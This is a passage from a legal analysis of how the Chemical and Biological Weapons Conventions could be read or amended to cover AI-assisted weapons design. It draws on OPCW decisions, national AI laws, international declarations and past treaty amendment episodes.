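The decision clearly binds the OPCW's own bodies. Under Article VIII, the Executive Council must act in line with the Conference's decisions, and the Secretariat must carry out the tasks the Conference gives it. The Director-General therefore had to ask the Scientific Advisory Board for further reviews, regardless of Russia's view of the vote.

The decision's effect on states is less clear. It cannot be a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention, because four parties rejected the text in writing. The whaling resolutions could not be one either, because Japan did not support them. So Russia was right that consensus matters, but the lack of consensus does not mean the decision has no legal effect.

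The International Law Commission accepts that an international organisation's practice in applying its founding treaty can help interpret that treaty. A court could therefore treat the decision as evidence of how the OPCW reads Article II, but give it less weight because of the opposition. The court could also rely on the treaty's text and the scientific findings, which do not depend on the vote. If it concluded that an airborne anaesthetic is an unsuitable type of chemical for police work, Russia would be bound by Article II even though it never accepted the decision.

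If one of the 85 states that voted in favour later gave its police an anaesthetic spray, it would have to explain why it had abandoned a reading it had publicly endorsed, unlike the ten states that voted against. It could hardly argue that the treaty left the matter to each state.

The 33 abstentions are ambiguous. Quinn reports that several delegations abstained in the session's roll-call votes because there was no consensus, and Pakistan's ambassador complained that decisions without consensus lead only to politicisation and "hollow grandstanding". An abstention for that reason does not show whether a government accepts the reading. If these governments later write the same limit into their police laws, that would be better evidence of agreement than their votes.

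A majority also has a practical way to hold the minority to its interpretation, because the same Conference reviews compliance. In April 2021 the members voted to suspend Syria's rights and privileges under the treaty, including its vote. They restored them only in July 2026, as reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria's case concerned undeclared weapons and chemical attacks, which are far more serious than a disputed police spray. Still, a state that loses a vote on what the treaty means could later lose a vote on whether it has complied. Russia warned in its paper that members would use the decision to make accusations, and that accusations can lead to sanctions.

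### The 2018 decision on attributing attacks

In June 2018, the members used a majority vote to give the Secretariat a new task, which was to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's fact-finding mission there had established only whether chemical weapons had been used. The vote, held at a special session, was 82 to 24, according to the encyclopaedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The Secretariat then set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

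In their *Joint Statement* (2018), issued a few weeks before the vote, China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela shared Western states' concerns about continuing chemical attacks. The dispute was mostly about who had the authority to assign blame. China later complained in its *Chinese Delegation's Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) that some states had "forcibly pushed" the decision through. In 2021, Laos still considered the team outside the treaty's mandate.

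That year Russia asked for a separate vote on the paragraphs about the team in the OPCW's annual report. It lost by 76 votes to 15, with 30 abstentions, and the members then adopted the whole report by 93 to 12. The budget passed by 102 votes to 12. The OPCW also had a special fund for computer systems supporting the 2018 decision, and the Secretariat was still circulating reports under that decision in 2025.

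The 2018 decision worked without the objectors' agreement because it gave tasks to the Secretariat. Russia could deny that the investigation team was lawful, but it could not stop the team from working or publishing its findings. The 2021 decision instead concerns what police forces do, so a government that rejects it can carry on as before until other members accuse it of a violation.

A majority at the OPCW can therefore change what the organisation does more easily than it can change what a reluctant government does. This matters for AI because much of what the OPCW could usefully do is work for the Secretariat.

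Outvoting other members also has a drawback. China's Foreign Ministry complained in November 2025 that members increasingly call for a vote by default and that this erodes the convention's authority. China has an interest in making that argument, since it was on the losing side in 2018 and 2021, but the abstentions in 2021 suggest that many other states have similar concerns.

### The OPCW's work on AI

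The Scientific Advisory Board has followed the subject for more than a decade. Its 2018 report had a section on big data and AI, and in 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry. In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states, industry and academia.

A temporary working group of 15 experts then studied the subject throughout 2025 and published its findings the following March as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that AI already helps chemists plan how to make a molecule and predict its properties, including toxicity. It warned that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. Automated or remotely controlled laboratories could also change the signs by which inspectors recognise a weapons programme.

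The group made 16 recommendations in five areas:

| Area | Number | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Follow AI in general, and automated laboratories in particular |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Work with AI developers, software vendors, journals and safety bodies; list signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process members' declarations, find anomalies and identify chemicals |
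| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; build simulators and a secure chatbot; study chemicals related to known agents |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train officials in member states; pair states that have advanced AI with those that do not |

None of the 16 recommendations is for the Conference to interpret the treaty. Most are tasks for the Secretariat, and many concern how the OPCW can use AI itself. The group's members were scientists and technologists, and their terms of reference covered six technical areas, such as synthesis planning and sensors, so the omission is unsurprising and is not evidence that the treaty fails to cover AI-designed chemicals. The Scientific Advisory Board had not recommended the 2021 decision either, as Russia pointed out at the time. Governments drew the legal conclusion themselves from the Board's findings about safety.

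The outreach recommendations come closest to the conduct that the assistance and prevention statements concern. The group wants the Secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The Secretariat would tell these companies about the risks and encourage them to govern their products. It would also draw up a list of signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Suggested signs include unusual patterns of queries and anonymous use of a tool for sensitive questions. A government could use the list of signs to make specific requests of developers, without any decision on whether Article VII requires it to regulate them.

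The November 2025 Conference had a separate agenda item on emerging technologies, unlike in 2021. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that the Secretariat circulated two notes on AI, one about the Rabat conference and one about a workshop on chemical safety and security. Thirteen delegations spoke, including those of China, India, Iran and Russia, as did the European Union. The members took no decision under the item.

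The working group's report came out four months after the 2025 session, so the first regular session at which members could take up its recommendations was the one scheduled for 23 to 27 November 2026.

If the 2021 case is any guide, a decision on AI would take many years. Thirteen years passed between the first Swiss paper and the vote, and at that pace an effort that began with the Rabat conference would end in 2037. But more than half of the thirteen years went on discussion before anyone submitted a draft. The draft itself took about two years, and sponsors of an AI text could now use the 2021 decision as a model.

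### The four statements at the OPCW

The coverage statement would be within the Conference's powers, and the members could adopt it without defining AI. Since the ban applies whatever part AI has played, nothing depends on whether a particular program counts as AI. This would remove the objection that Russia pressed hardest in 2021. The 2021 decision also offers helpful language, because in its preamble the members underlined that the prohibitions are not limited to listed chemicals. (Changes to the lists themselves follow a separate procedure, which the members used in 2019.)

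Sponsors should seek consensus for this statement, for the same reason as at a BWC review conference. A vote of 85 to 10 would add little to a reading that the text already supports, and it would record ten governments as refusing to endorse that reading, even if they objected only to holding a vote.

Adopting the coverage statement by consensus might not make it a subsequent agreement, because it would not count as one if a government dissociated itself from the consensus. At the 2025 session, Brazil did this with a decision on restoring Syria's rights, which the members adopted without a vote, and Russia did it with the budget.

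The CWC supports the assistance statement better than the BWC does, because its ban on assistance is wider. The sponsors could follow the 2021 wording and declare that knowingly supplying an AI system to a chemical weapons programme "is understood to be" assistance. The 2021 text covered one kind of chemical, one form of delivery and one purpose, and an AI text would need to be similarly narrow. If the sponsors left out "knowingly", opponents could argue that the Conference was creating a new obligation by making software companies' home governments responsible for customers they did not know about.

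A vote would do less harm here than with the coverage statement, because the application to AI is less obvious and governments that voted in favour would commit themselves to a definite reading. It would still not settle how to treat open-weight models. A majority could declare that publishing a model's weights is assistance, but the states that host the developers, whose votes would matter most, might oppose it.

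Members could base the prevention statement on Article VI as well as Article VII. Like Article IV of the BWC, Article VI requires "necessary measures" and leaves governments to choose them. If the Conference decided that these measures include regulating AI developers, critics would call the decision a disguised amendment, and their argument would be stronger than in 2021. That year the Conference restricted the use of toxic chemicals, which the treaty regulates directly, but here it would be telling governments to regulate an industry that may never handle a chemical.

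The 2018 decision suggests a more modest approach. The Secretariat already reports to the Conference every year on the laws that members have adopted under Article VII. By a two-thirds vote, the Conference could ask it to add a section on rules for AI tools used in chemistry. Governments would not have to adopt such rules or answer the Secretariat's questions, but the report would show which had done nothing. States that voted against the request could not stop the Secretariat from compiling the section.

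Like the 2021 decision, the threshold statement would have the Conference exclude a whole category from permitted purposes without examining each case. But the 2021 decision concerned toxic chemicals, to which the phrase "purposes not prohibited" applies, and it excluded only one purpose. Under the threshold statement, a model above the threshold would be presumed to have no permitted purpose.

The members also had a scientific finding that nobody could currently use these aerosols safely in police work. They have no comparable finding about capable AI models, which chemists use lawfully every day. If two-thirds of the members nevertheless adopted the statement, the opponents' 2021 argument would be right this time, because the Conference would be adding a rule that the treaty's text cannot support.

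A threshold could still help the Secretariat set priorities. The working group wants it to keep a list of vendors of synthesis-planning tools, and the Conference could instruct it to start by contacting those whose tools exceed a defined level of capability. The Scientific Advisory Board could revise the level as models improve, much as it reviews the science behind the 2021 decision. A company whose tools exceeded the threshold would receive a letter and perhaps a visit, with no presumption that it had done anything wrong.

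## State practice outside the treaty meetings

Governments also interpret a treaty through their actions, such as passing laws to carry it out, refusing exports or making statements at the UN. If these actions establish that all the parties read the treaty the same way, they count as subsequent practice under the Vienna Convention, even without a conference decision.

State practice has added a requirement to a treaty before. Article 5 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before they land en route, but governments demanded it. The International Law Commission reports that this long-standing practice led to general acceptance that the article requires permission. In principle, a similar practice of regulating AI developers could make the prevention statement the accepted meaning of Article IV of the BWC.

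### What would have to be shown

Only a state's conduct counts as practice under a treaty. Parliaments, courts and even junior officials can act for a state, but companies normally cannot. When the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal considered settlements between Iran's central bank and American commercial banks, it attributed the central bank's conduct to Iran but did not attribute the commercial banks' conduct to the United States. By the same reasoning, the thresholds for biological weapons in Anthropic's safety policies are not American practice under the BWC.

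The state must also be applying the treaty in question. The International Law Commission counts laws passed "for the purpose of implementing a treaty", even before anyone enforces them. A law on the same subject that is not linked to the treaty is much weaker evidence. In the *Jan Mayen* case (1993), over a sea boundary between Denmark and Norway, the ICJ seems to have accepted that a later treaty in the same field could help interpret an earlier one, but it declined to use the later treaty because it did not refer to the earlier one.

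State practice carries more weight in interpreting a treaty when it is consistent. The WTO's Appellate Body has looked for a "concordant, common and consistent" series of acts, but the International Law Commission does not treat this as a minimum and accepts that a single act can be enough if it establishes the parties' agreement.

Finally, the other parties must accept the practice, though not all of them need to take part in it. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration, Argentina's silence counted against it because Chile's acts on the disputed islands were public, Argentina knew of them, and Chile could only have based them on the two countries' treaty. A government has much less reason to react when another country regulates its AI companies without mentioning the BWC. Courts have also been reluctant to expect a response to foreign parliamentary proceedings, even when a government's own diplomats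 had reported them.

For the BWC, "the other parties" come from a membership of 190. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives that total after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, one more than UNODA's web page lists. Conduct by only some parties can still serve as a supplementary means of interpretation. In a dispute over American copyright law, a WTO panel used several countries' statutes to confirm its reading of a treaty, but declined to say whether those statutes amounted to subsequent practice.

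### National laws on frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to its preamble, these include ways AI can make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers these weapons.

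None of the three laws is framed as implementing the BWC or the CWC. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market and excluded systems used exclusively for military purposes, although military programmes are the main concern of both conventions.

A further problem is that neither California nor New York speaks for the United States in foreign affairs. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the practice of local officials can count if it is unequivocal and the national government can be expected to know of it and does not contradict it within a reasonable time. In a dispute over taxes on the pensions of retired UNESCO staff in France, the arbitrators accepted in principle that the French tax office's failure to collect was relevant practice, but gave decisive weight to contrary statements by the French government. In December 2025 President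 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is about who should regulate AI, not about what the BWC means, but it makes California's law hard to present as an American reading of Article IV.

The best precedent for using national laws as evidence is the *Virginia G* case (2014), in which Panama sued Guinea-Bissau for seizing a tanker that had refuelled foreign fishing boats off its coast. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that several states regulated such refuelling, that nobody had manifestly objected and that ships generally complied. However, those laws were evidence that coastal states *may* regulate refuelling, whereas the prevention statement is about what states *must* do. Nobody disputes that the BWC allows states to pass AI laws, but a parliament that passes one might believe that Article IV requires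 it or might just think it wise, and the text would look the same either way.

A trend in national law can sometimes show that a duty has expanded. The International Law Commission cites "necessary" in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as an example of a term whose meaning may evolve. In *Yoon and Choi*, the UN Human Rights Committee read that article as giving some protection to conscientious objectors, partly because more and more countries with conscription had introduced alternatives to military service. One could similarly argue that regulating AI developers is becoming one of the "necessary measures" in Article IV of the BWC. But the BWC has no equivalent of the Covenant's standing committee, which hears complaints and can announce such a change.

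Existing laws are evidence against the threshold statement because they set different thresholds and let developers sell models that exceed them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations needs extra safeguards, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Legislators would probably not have allowed these sales if they thought such models had no peaceful justification.

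China has no comparable statute, but a Chinese standards committee warned in its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Because the framework is not binding, it shows that Chinese officials share the concern but does not show that China accepts a legal duty.

### Export controls and Resolution 1540

The Australia Group's members act with the conventions in mind. Their guidelines refer to both treaties, and Smith and colleagues list the group's control lists among the instruments that support Article III of the BWC. An entry added in 2021 covers software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The entry would not cover a model that only proposes sequences and is not made to run a synthesiser. Even so, it is relevant practice for the assistance statement, because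 it lists design software among the things governments should keep from weapon-makers.

The Australia Group's practice is hard to treat as accepted by all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the group, and the long dispute over whether its controls are compatible with Article X amounts to an open objection, which weakens the case for acceptance more than silence would. The group's lists are evidence only of how its own members read Article III.

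Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, so it avoids the problem of numbers. It requires governments to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons, and to prohibit others from assisting or financing those efforts. In paragraph 5, the Council declared that nothing in the resolution should be interpreted to alter the rights and obligations of parties to either convention. A government that outlawed help to terrorists after 2004 may simply have been obeying the Council, so its law is weak evidence of how it reads Article III.

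The resolution may be more useful as a source of duties than as evidence of interpretation. It requires controls on "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design the weapons and is covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A government that put biological design models on its own list would have an international duty to control them effectively, regardless of how the BWC's other parties interpreted Article III.

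### Resolutions and declarations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both covered only non-military uses. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. This is the broadest support for anything like the coverage statement, but the resolution refers to international law in general, not to either weapons convention. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States used the Assembly's disarmament committee to invite countries to join an initiative on AI and the BWC. The initiative concerns using AI to check compliance, not whether the ban covers AI.

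The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the clearest link between AI and the conventions. The ministers recognised that a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. In the next sentence they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, "such as" the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations".

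A court would have to strain the wording of this passage to find an interpretation of the conventions in it. The ministers mentioned the conventions alongside the risk, but did not say that helping someone through an AI model is prohibited assistance, or that a government must regulate developers. The final phrase leaves each state's obligations unchanged. Still, the passage is good evidence that the signatories regard the conventions as relevant to AI, which is most of the support the coverage statement needs.

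The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories. China took part in the summit but is not on the list, and neither is Russia. Israel is on the list but is not a party to either convention, so under the Commission's approach its view does not count as practice under them. That leaves 26 parties, about one in seven of the BWC's members.

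The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A model with adequate safeguards could therefore stay on the market, as it could under the companies' own thresholds. Even the governments most interested in thresholds were thus not proposing the threshold statement's presumption.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is less useful here. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with a focus on misuse in areas that include "the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the Call's only reference to such weapons. They list earlier AI summits and a Security Council meeting among the processes they are building on, but no weapons treaty. The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's resolution on treaty interpretation exclude agreements that only set up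 a practical arrangement, which fairly describes the Call.

Published versions of the Paris call differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Governments would need to settle such differences before anyone could rely on the text as a shared legal position.

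Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the Call, but their signatures are not state practice. The developers among the signatories acknowledge the risk that users will strip safeguards from a model, and that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight release. This touches on the hardest problem for the assistance statement, but it commits no government to a view. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

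| Evidence | Refers to the conventions? | States involved | Major states missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | 27 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| California and New York laws | No | Parts of one | All others |
| Australia Group controls | Yes | 42, plus the EU | China, Russia |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, but disclaims any change to them | All UN members | None |
| General Assembly vote on military AI | No | 159 in favour | Russia (voted against) |
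| AI Seoul Summit statement | Yes | 27, plus the EU | China, Russia |
| Paris Call, as listed by the Dutch government | No | 9 | United States, China, Russia, India |

Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed both the 2024 and the 2026 declarations. The 2024 declaration named the conventions and the 2026 one did not, so the one useful wording has not become regular practice.

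The omission could even weaken the case for applying the BWC to AI. In a 1996 opinion, the ICJ found that old treaties against "poison or poisoned weapons" did not cover nuclear weapons, partly because the parties "have not treated them as referring to nuclear weapons". A government might similarly argue that states have regulated AI for years without treating it as a matter for the BWC. This argument is weak against the coverage statement, which the 2006 declaration supports, but stronger against the prevention statement, which has no such agreement behind it.

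Governments could fix much of this with little effort. Parliaments could cite Article IV of the BWC in the preambles of their AI laws, and ministries could report those laws in the treaty's annual confidence-building returns, which already have a form for legislation. Other parties would then have notice of both the law and its legal basis, and their silence would begin to count as evidence that they accept this reading of Article IV, though only as weak evidence while the returns remain so patchy.

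### How international law came to cover cyber operations

Governments have agreed on an interpretation of existing law for a new technology before, when they accepted that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Russia raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998. The first UN group of governmental experts on it began work in 2004 and ended without agreement. A second group reported in 2010 but did not settle the legal question. In 2013 a third group, with experts from 15 countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies.

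That took 15 years from Russia's first resolution in 1998 and nine from the first group. In 2015 a larger group added detail, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report. A working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the reading in 2021.

The experts agreed in general terms that the Charter applies, but not on when a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack or how a victim may respond. Talks in the next group broke down in 2017 over such questions, including self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Governments still disagree about basics such as sovereignty. Britain argued in 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate, and France took the opposite view a year later.

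The process also depended on features that the AI evidence lacks. Governments chose the experts, the major rivals all took part, and the groups discussed international law explicitly, so nobody had to infer a legal position from statutes passed for other reasons. Although no treaty body was involved, the agreement came from formal meetings that worked by consensus, where any major power could block agreement, as happened in 2017.

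The BWC's parties are already further along on the coverage statement than the cyber experts were in 2013, because their 2006 declaration applies Article I to new science in general. A process for AI like the cyber experts' might therefore confirm the coverage statement fairly quickly. The assistance and prevention statements raise questions about what the law requires in particular cases, which are more like the questions that divided the experts in 2017.

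Dozens of governments have published national positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, and in 2024 the African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members. A foreign ministry could do the same for AI and the weapons conventions without anyone's permission, by stating in a few pages what it thinks "develop", "assist" and "necessary measures" cover. Other governments could then accept or reject that legal interpretation.

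## Formal amendment

A rule that the existing text cannot support, such as the threshold statement, requires an amendment. Each convention has an article on how to amend it. Under the BWC, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only the states that accept it. Under the CWC, an amendment binds every party, but any one can block it by voting against it. The parties have never amended an article of either treaty.

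### Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention

Any party to the BWC may propose an amendment. According to NTI's summary, once a majority of the parties have accepted it, it takes effect for those states, and for each of the others on the day that state accepts. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026) counts 189 parties, so 95 would have to accept, or 96 on SIPRI's count of 190. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a stricter rule for amendments, because the majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

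As Tuzmukhamedov points out, Article XI does not specify a forum for negotiating amendments. A government can send its proposed text to the three depositaries, and the article does not require a conference to debate it first. The default rules of the Vienna Convention would still give every party the right to take part in the negotiations.

After the 95th acceptance, the amended BWC would apply among the states that had accepted it, and the original would still govern their dealings with the other parties. If 95 states accepted the threshold statement as an amendment and 94 did not, a vaccine institute in one country might have to justify a design model that its partner institute abroad could run without any presumption against it. Article XI also doesn't require the 95 to include any country whose companies train advanced models.

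The parties knew that an amendment could split them. In 1996 the BWC Review Conference stressed that states should in principle use Article XI in a way that does not affect the convention's universality. This was a political request for near-unanimity, although the legal rule requires only a majority.

### Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a longer procedure. A member sends its proposed text to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it. If at least a third of the members (65 of 193) support considering it further within 30 days, an Amendment Conference meets, normally straight after the members' next regular session and never less than 60 days after the text was circulated.

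The Amendment Conference adopts the text if a majority of all parties (97) vote for it and none vote against it. The amendment binds all 193 parties, including those that abstained or were absent, thirty days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

Under this arrangement, each vote in favour adds a ratification that the amendment needs. The OPCW recorded 157 parties at its November 2025 session. If all of them had voted for an amendment, it would have needed 157 ratifications, but if 97 had voted for it and 60 had abstained, it would have needed only 97. Sponsors would therefore do best with votes from 97 governments that can ratify quickly and abstentions from the rest. Even then, any government that voted in favour could block the amendment by not ratifying it.

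The 2021 decision on aerosolised chemicals passed by 85 votes to 10, but it would have failed as an amendment. It was 12 votes short of a majority of all parties, and a single vote against would have blocked it. Russia and its allies argued that the sponsors should have used the amendment procedure. That procedure would have given each objecting state a veto, which helps to explain why they preferred it but doesn't make their legal argument wrong.

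### Iran's proposal to ban use

At the BWC's 1996 review conference, the same governments dealt with the same question by both amendment and interpretation within two weeks, which comes close to a controlled comparison of the two methods.

Article I of the BWC does not list "use" among its prohibited acts. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered use, but many governments had joined it on conditions. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), they would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. In effect, they had kept a right to retaliate in kind. Some BWC parties had not joined the Protocol at all, and France still counted 40 of them in 2022.

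Iran proposed adding "use" to Article I and to the convention's title in its one-page *A proposal* (1996). On the opening day of the BWC Review Conference, 25 November, Iran's delegate said his government had officially submitted an amendment, and he asked for a special agenda item. The president, Sir Michael Weston of Britain, suggested adopting the agenda first and holding consultations on the request. The Committee of the Whole then took up the proposal under "other matters", according to its report.

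South Africa offered another solution in a working paper titled "The use of BTW: A violation of Article I of the BTWC", which appears in a list of conference documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The reasoning behind the title is that nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring or retaining the agent, and a state that means to release an agent on an enemy no longer has a peaceful justification for holding it. Tuzmukhamedov adds that Article I bans equipment "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes, and that the words "never in any circumstances" rule out use in retaliation.

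Delegations disagreed over whether this was enough. A conference summary on the FAS website reports that some thought the bans on developing and stockpiling weapons already amounted in practice to a ban on use, while others wanted an explicit ban to prevent confusion.

Both sides wanted use to be illegal, but an amendment carried a risk that a declaration did not. Adding the word "use" would have implied that the treaty had previously allowed it, and under Article XI the amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it. A state that did not accept it could have argued that use was still lawful for it, with the amendment as its best evidence.

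### What the conference decided

On 6 December, eleven days after Iran's request, the conference adopted its final document without objection. In the section on Article I, the parties reaffirmed that their use of agents or toxins "in any way and under any circumstances" for non-peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". They made the same point in the solemn declaration and in the section on Article IV. By using the verb "reaffirms", they presented the ban on use as something the treaty had always contained.

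The parties noted that the depositaries were notifying all states parties of Iran's proposed amendment, and encouraged every government to send in its views. A majority could then ask the depositaries to call a conference to decide. Governments were to say whether the convention needed an amendment "to make clear explicitly" that the use of biological weapons "is effectively prohibited". This wording protected the declaration, because a government could answer yes or no without suggesting that use was legal.

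The convention had nearly 140 parties at the time, so Iran would have needed the active support of about 70 governments for a majority. Fewer than 80 states had sent delegations to Geneva. No amendment conference ever met.

The proposal did not go away, however. BWPP (2006) warned that proposals to ban use explicitly might re-emerge despite the declaration. On the fourth day of the 2006 review conference, Russia, one of the depositaries, informed delegates of Iran's request, according to IDSA's *Update on the 6th BTWC Review Conference*. Iran restated the proposal in April 2022, at a preparatory meeting for the ninth review conference. In BWPP's *Article VI to Article XI of the article-by-article review* (2022), Guthrie corrected his suggestion of the day before that Iran was no longer pressing it.

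Iran now seems to have other priorities. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali BAHREINI before the 2025 Meeting of States*, Bahreini (2025) called for a legally binding instrument on compliance and for governments to withdraw their remaining reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but did not mention the amendment.

### What each method delivered

In more than a quarter of a century, the amendment had led only to a notification and some reminders. The declaration gave the parties an agreed reading within two weeks, and they have kept it. In the 2006 text, which the BWC Seventh Review Conference reprinted, they repeated the sentence on use and added that they would condemn any use for non-peaceful purposes "by anyone at any time". They reaffirmed the reading in 2011. Tuzmukhamedov writes that the convention bans use "by means of interpretation of its text" and the parties' later understandings.

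The part of the declaration about violating Article I refers to use "by the States Parties", so it does not cover terrorists. The word "effectively" is also more cautious than the wording the amendment would have contained. Some governments still wanted an explicit rule and got one in another treaty in 2017, when the parties to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court amended it to make the use of biological weapons a war crime. That amendment, too, does not bind every party to the treaty.

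Negotiators working on a verification protocol had drafted wording on pests and disease-carrying insects and on the meaning of "hostile purposes". Some of it would have changed the convention's scope, which was beyond their mandate. Graham Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, written for the 2001 meeting, recommended addressing these questions in that meeting's final declaration instead, because the 1996 conference had "successfully addressed" the use of biological weapons that way. The 2001 conference broke up without a declaration, so the method went untested on those questions.

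Use was also an unusually easy case. No delegation needed to defend a right to use biological weapons, and the convention's existing words made it hard to avoid concluding that use was banned. The coverage statement on AI is similar in both respects, because a pathogen is a biological agent whoever or whatever designed it. The threshold statement differs because the words of Article I cannot support it. The 1996 episode is therefore a good argument for dealing with coverage by declaration, but it doesn't show that a declaration can do everything an amendment can.

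### Adding nerve agents to the schedules

The CWC has a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, and the parties used it after an attack in England. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia fell critically ill in Salisbury after contact with one of the Novichok family of nerve agents. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after contact with the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

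Novichok agents were not on the CWC's schedules. The general purpose criterion still made the attack illegal, but governments did not have to declare these agents to the OPCW as they did listed chemicals, and the inspection rules for listed chemicals did not apply.

Article XV allows any party to propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, under its ordinary rules for matters of substance. An approved change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, without ratification by national parliaments.

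Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia had meanwhile proposed a longer list, on which the Council could not at first agree. Russia then objected to the Western proposal within the 90-day objection period, so both proposals were due to go to the Conference.

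In the months that followed, Russia dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its list, and the Council recommended the shorter version in October. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, the Western one as decision C-24/DEC.4 and the Russian one as C-24/DEC.5. The four new entries, the first additions to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020.

The whole procedure took 600 days from the first proposal. Without an objection, the time limits add up to about 360 days. The objection added about eight months, but it also gave Russia a reason to negotiate, and both sides got their chemicals on the list. The governments changed the treaty's annex while they were accusing each other over an attempted murder.

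### Why a list of chemicals could change so easily

The drafters could allow a quick procedure because the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Adding a chemical to them changes which rules on declaration, inspection and trade apply to it, but not the ban itself. Article XV therefore lets every change to the Annex on Chemicals go through the quick procedure. Changes to the other annexes qualify only if they are purely administrative or technical, and the article excludes some provisions altogether, including the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another.

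A change from 1999 shows what "technical" means. The verification annex required governments to notify the OPCW 30 days before they transferred any Schedule 1 chemical to another country. One such chemical is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for medical tests. The parties agreed that governments could give notice at the time of transfer when sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes.

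Besides sorting chemicals for inspectors, Schedule 1 restricts who may hold them and why. Governments may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. They may not hold them for industry or farming, which are permitted purposes for other toxic chemicals. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 therefore narrows the lawful reasons for having it, which makes the schedule the closest thing in either convention to the threshold statement.

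The guidelines for Schedule 1 explain why governments accept this. The criteria include whether states have developed or used the chemical as a weapon and whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Novichok agents clearly met both. A general-purpose AI model would fail the second, as would a design model that vaccine researchers rely on.

### What the quick procedure could do about AI

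The Annex on Chemicals lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, so states could not add an AI model or program to it. They could add chemicals that an AI system had designed, but adding them one at a time would be too slow, since a system such as MegaSyn can propose thousands within hours and the 2019 changes took 600 days. Entries that describe whole families by their structure, as the Western proposal did, cover many compounds that nobody has made yet. But a family entry only works if chemists know which structures to worry about, and AI tools are useful because they can search beyond the known families.

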